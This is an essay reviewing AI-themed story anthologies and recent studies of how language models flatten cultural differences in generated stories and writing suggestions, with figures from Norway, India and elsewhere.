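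Yussuf Balkan, who grew up in Kazakhstan, wrote about an AI career adviser there called Baqyt, the Kazakh word for happiness. Baqyt advises 19-year-old Aidana to teach music, although her parents want her to become a lawyer, and she slowly persuades them. Companies use Baqyt's data to trick students into joining their programs until the government requires consent and an explanation of how the system makes its choices. Baqyt has a Kazakh name and voice, but it bases its advice on what will make Aidana happy rather than on what her family wants. A reader could see that as liberating or as a foreign idea presented as Kazakh, and Balkan clearly sees it as liberating.

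Most of the students wrote more about the dangers of AI than about culture. Four of the stories take place in Kazakhstan, Vietnam or Japan, but others are about malfunctioning robots on Mars or a brain implant that floods its users with the worst of the internet. The booklet shows that beginners can use the collection as a model. No one knows whether the students learned more from the collection than they would have from a good article about AI.

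### Stories about AI that people already live with

Data & Society, a research institute in New York, published a similar anthology, *Parables of AI in/from the Majority World* (Singh, Lara Guzmán and Davison, 2022). It collects original stories that grew out of a workshop in October 2021. "Majority world" means the regions where most people live, and the storytellers come from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia. Most of the Tech Policy Lab's authors, by contrast, were working in North America or Europe.

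*Telling Stories* mostly imagines what AI might do, while the storytellers in *Parables* describe everyday life with systems already in use. A policymaker could therefore treat *Parables* more like testimony and check whether a system works the way the storyteller describes. *Telling Stories* is more useful for systems that nobody has built yet, whose plans are still easy to change.

The lab wanted to prepare policymakers and technologists for what might come, while Singh and the other editors of *Parables* wanted to help people make sense of systems they usually know only by their inputs and outputs. In their view, a story becomes a parable when its listeners value it enough to take responsibility for passing it on, so by that standard neither editors nor authors can decide whether they have produced one.

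### Testing AI's own stories

Antonialli's worry about exported AI has become easier to test. When the lab's authors met in 2018, AI could not write a convincing short story. Now it can, and researchers have tested whether its stories differ from one culture to another. They seem to have come to the question through research on bias in language models, not through the book.

In *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Jill Walker Rettberg, who studies digital narrative at the University of Bergen, fears that chatbots will displace stories like *When the Robbers Came to Cardamom Town* with American ones. Generations of Norwegian children have grown up with this story, in which a kind policeman and the townspeople reform three hungry thieves, who later save the town from a fire. Rettberg connects it to Norway's preference for rehabilitation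 over punishment.

Unlike that essay, *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) supports its argument with data. Rettberg and Wigers had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all, changing only the nationality in the prompt. In nearly all the stories they examined, someone lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition, often with a festival. The Norwegian stories have fjords and forest spirits, and 20 of the 50 are called "The Whispering Pines". The plot is almost the opposite in Norway's best-known folktales, whose hero, the Ash Lad, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

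The model also softened real conflicts. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, and the villagers respond by painting murals and holding vigils until a peace agreement lets them go home. Rettberg and Wigers suspect this happens because models favor the most common patterns in their training text and because OpenAI filters out violent material. More stories from other countries might help with the first problem but would do little about the filtering.

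The study tested only one small model with one bare prompt, and Rettberg and Wigers ask whether the prompt caused some of the sameness. They closely read the stories for only four nationalities and sampled many others. They also had no matching set of human stories for comparison, and a person asked to write a "potential Norwegian story" for strangers might well include a fjord too.

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay et al., 2026) presents a way to measure the problem. It distinguishes templated localization, which puts local names and objects into a generic story, from holistic localization, in which a culture also shapes the plot and values. The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model generated five children's stories for each combination of 125 topics and 193 nationalities, for a total of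 120,625 stories per model.

The measurement has two steps:

1. The researchers scored how strongly each word was associated with each nationality. They then removed the most strongly associated words, a little at a time, until a trained classifier could no longer tell which country a story was for.
2. They compared what remained. If the stories share a template, they should look more alike once the local words are gone. One measure was the number of four-word sequences that two stories have in common, as a share of all those found in either.

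On GPT-4o mini's full stories, the classifier scored 0.968 out of 1, against 0.005 for random guessing. Removing 11 percent of the vocabulary reduced the score to the level of guessing, and the other models required removing 9 to 17 percent. After the removal, the overlap in four-word sequences between countries rose by 28 percent for GPT-4o mini and also rose for every other model. A sentence introducing "a young boy named" somebody appeared for all 193 nationalities. One school in a South Korean story is named after the hanbok, a traditional dress.

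These results support the idea of a loose shared template. Even after the 28 percent increase, two of GPT-4o mini's stories on the same topic for different countries shared only about 2 percent of their four-word sequences. Because the method compares only wording, it could miss the same plot told in different words. Children's stories about honesty or corruption may also be alike partly because adults everywhere like to end them with a lesson. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that genre may matter, and that they used only English and a single simple prompt.

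### Writing with AI suggestions

A tool that finishes people's own sentences is harder to ignore than dull AI stories about Norway. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. The participants wrote in English about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for leave. Sixty-five of them, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

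The suggestions made Indian and American essays more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale with a maximum of 1. To find the direction of the change, the researchers compared AI-assisted essays from each country with unassisted essays from the other. Indians' essays moved toward Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' essays moved toward Indians' by 0.12, both small effects.

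The model's first suggestion for a favorite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. One Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali. Another, who used AI, wrote about family gatherings and "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which could describe a holiday almost anywhere.

The emails had no festivals or dishes to reveal a writer's background, but a classifier could still tell Indian from American emails 83 percent of the time when people wrote alone. When they had AI suggestions, that fell to 60 percent. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that AI changes style as well as content. But the common suggestions for this task included stock phrases such as "finds you well", so both groups may have been moving toward standard office English rather than a specifically American style.

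AI also supplied more of the text in the Indian participants' essays (53 percent, against 42 percent for the Americans), and that alone might explain why their writing shifted more. The researchers count this heavier reliance as part of the harm, because people in different cultures do use AI differently. That is reasonable for judging what happens in practice, but it doesn't show whether each suggestion influences Indians more than Americans. The sample was small, and Indians who take paid online studies in English may already be closer to American culture than most Indians are.

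### Newer models

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) tested more capable models and asked people to judge stories set in their own area. They recruited 108 annotators from 71 parts of India. Each read five stories of about 1,000 words, in English or an Indian language, and marked any passage that misrepresented the area. Annotators marked at least one passage in 88 percent of the 540 stories. The table gives the averages for each model.

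| Model | Misrepresentations per story | Relatability (1 to 5) | Share of cultural items misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 3.3 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 3.3 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 2.8 | 10.9% |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 2.7 | 11.4% |

Llama's stories had a low error count, but they also mentioned the fewest cultural items, which left fewer chances for error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories mentioned the most and had the smallest share wrong. Aya, whose developers designed it to be multicultural, did worst.

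The 88 percent figure sounds worse than it is, since a single spelling mistake or cliché was enough for a story to count, and the study had no human-written stories for comparison. When Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors into direct questions, the models answered 77 percent of them correctly in English and 60 percent in Indian languages. So the models often had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it in their stories, and giving them more facts about India may not help much.

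In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) tested Claude Sonnet and Gemini on three Indian traditions: a Rajasthani epic, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folktales. On average, both models' stories were closer to the tradition named in the prompt than to the other two, so the models could tell them apart. Stories for different traditions also resembled each other, with similarities of 0.52 to 0.66, but these numbers are hard to interpret because Rathore did not measure how similar the original texts are to each other. The sample was also small, at 54 stories. The results looked worse when Rathore prompted in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali, perhaps partly because the reference texts were in English.

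AI has improved a good deal since GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the error counts are probably out of date. Fewer errors would not necessarily mean more variety, though. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) asked frontier models to state the morals of stories in several languages. Their answers closely resembled people's but varied less from language to language. When readers chose between morals written by people, they preferred those from their own culture. Yet they preferred the AI's morals to the human ones in every condition, so companies that train models on readers' preferences may have little reason to make the models' answers more varied.
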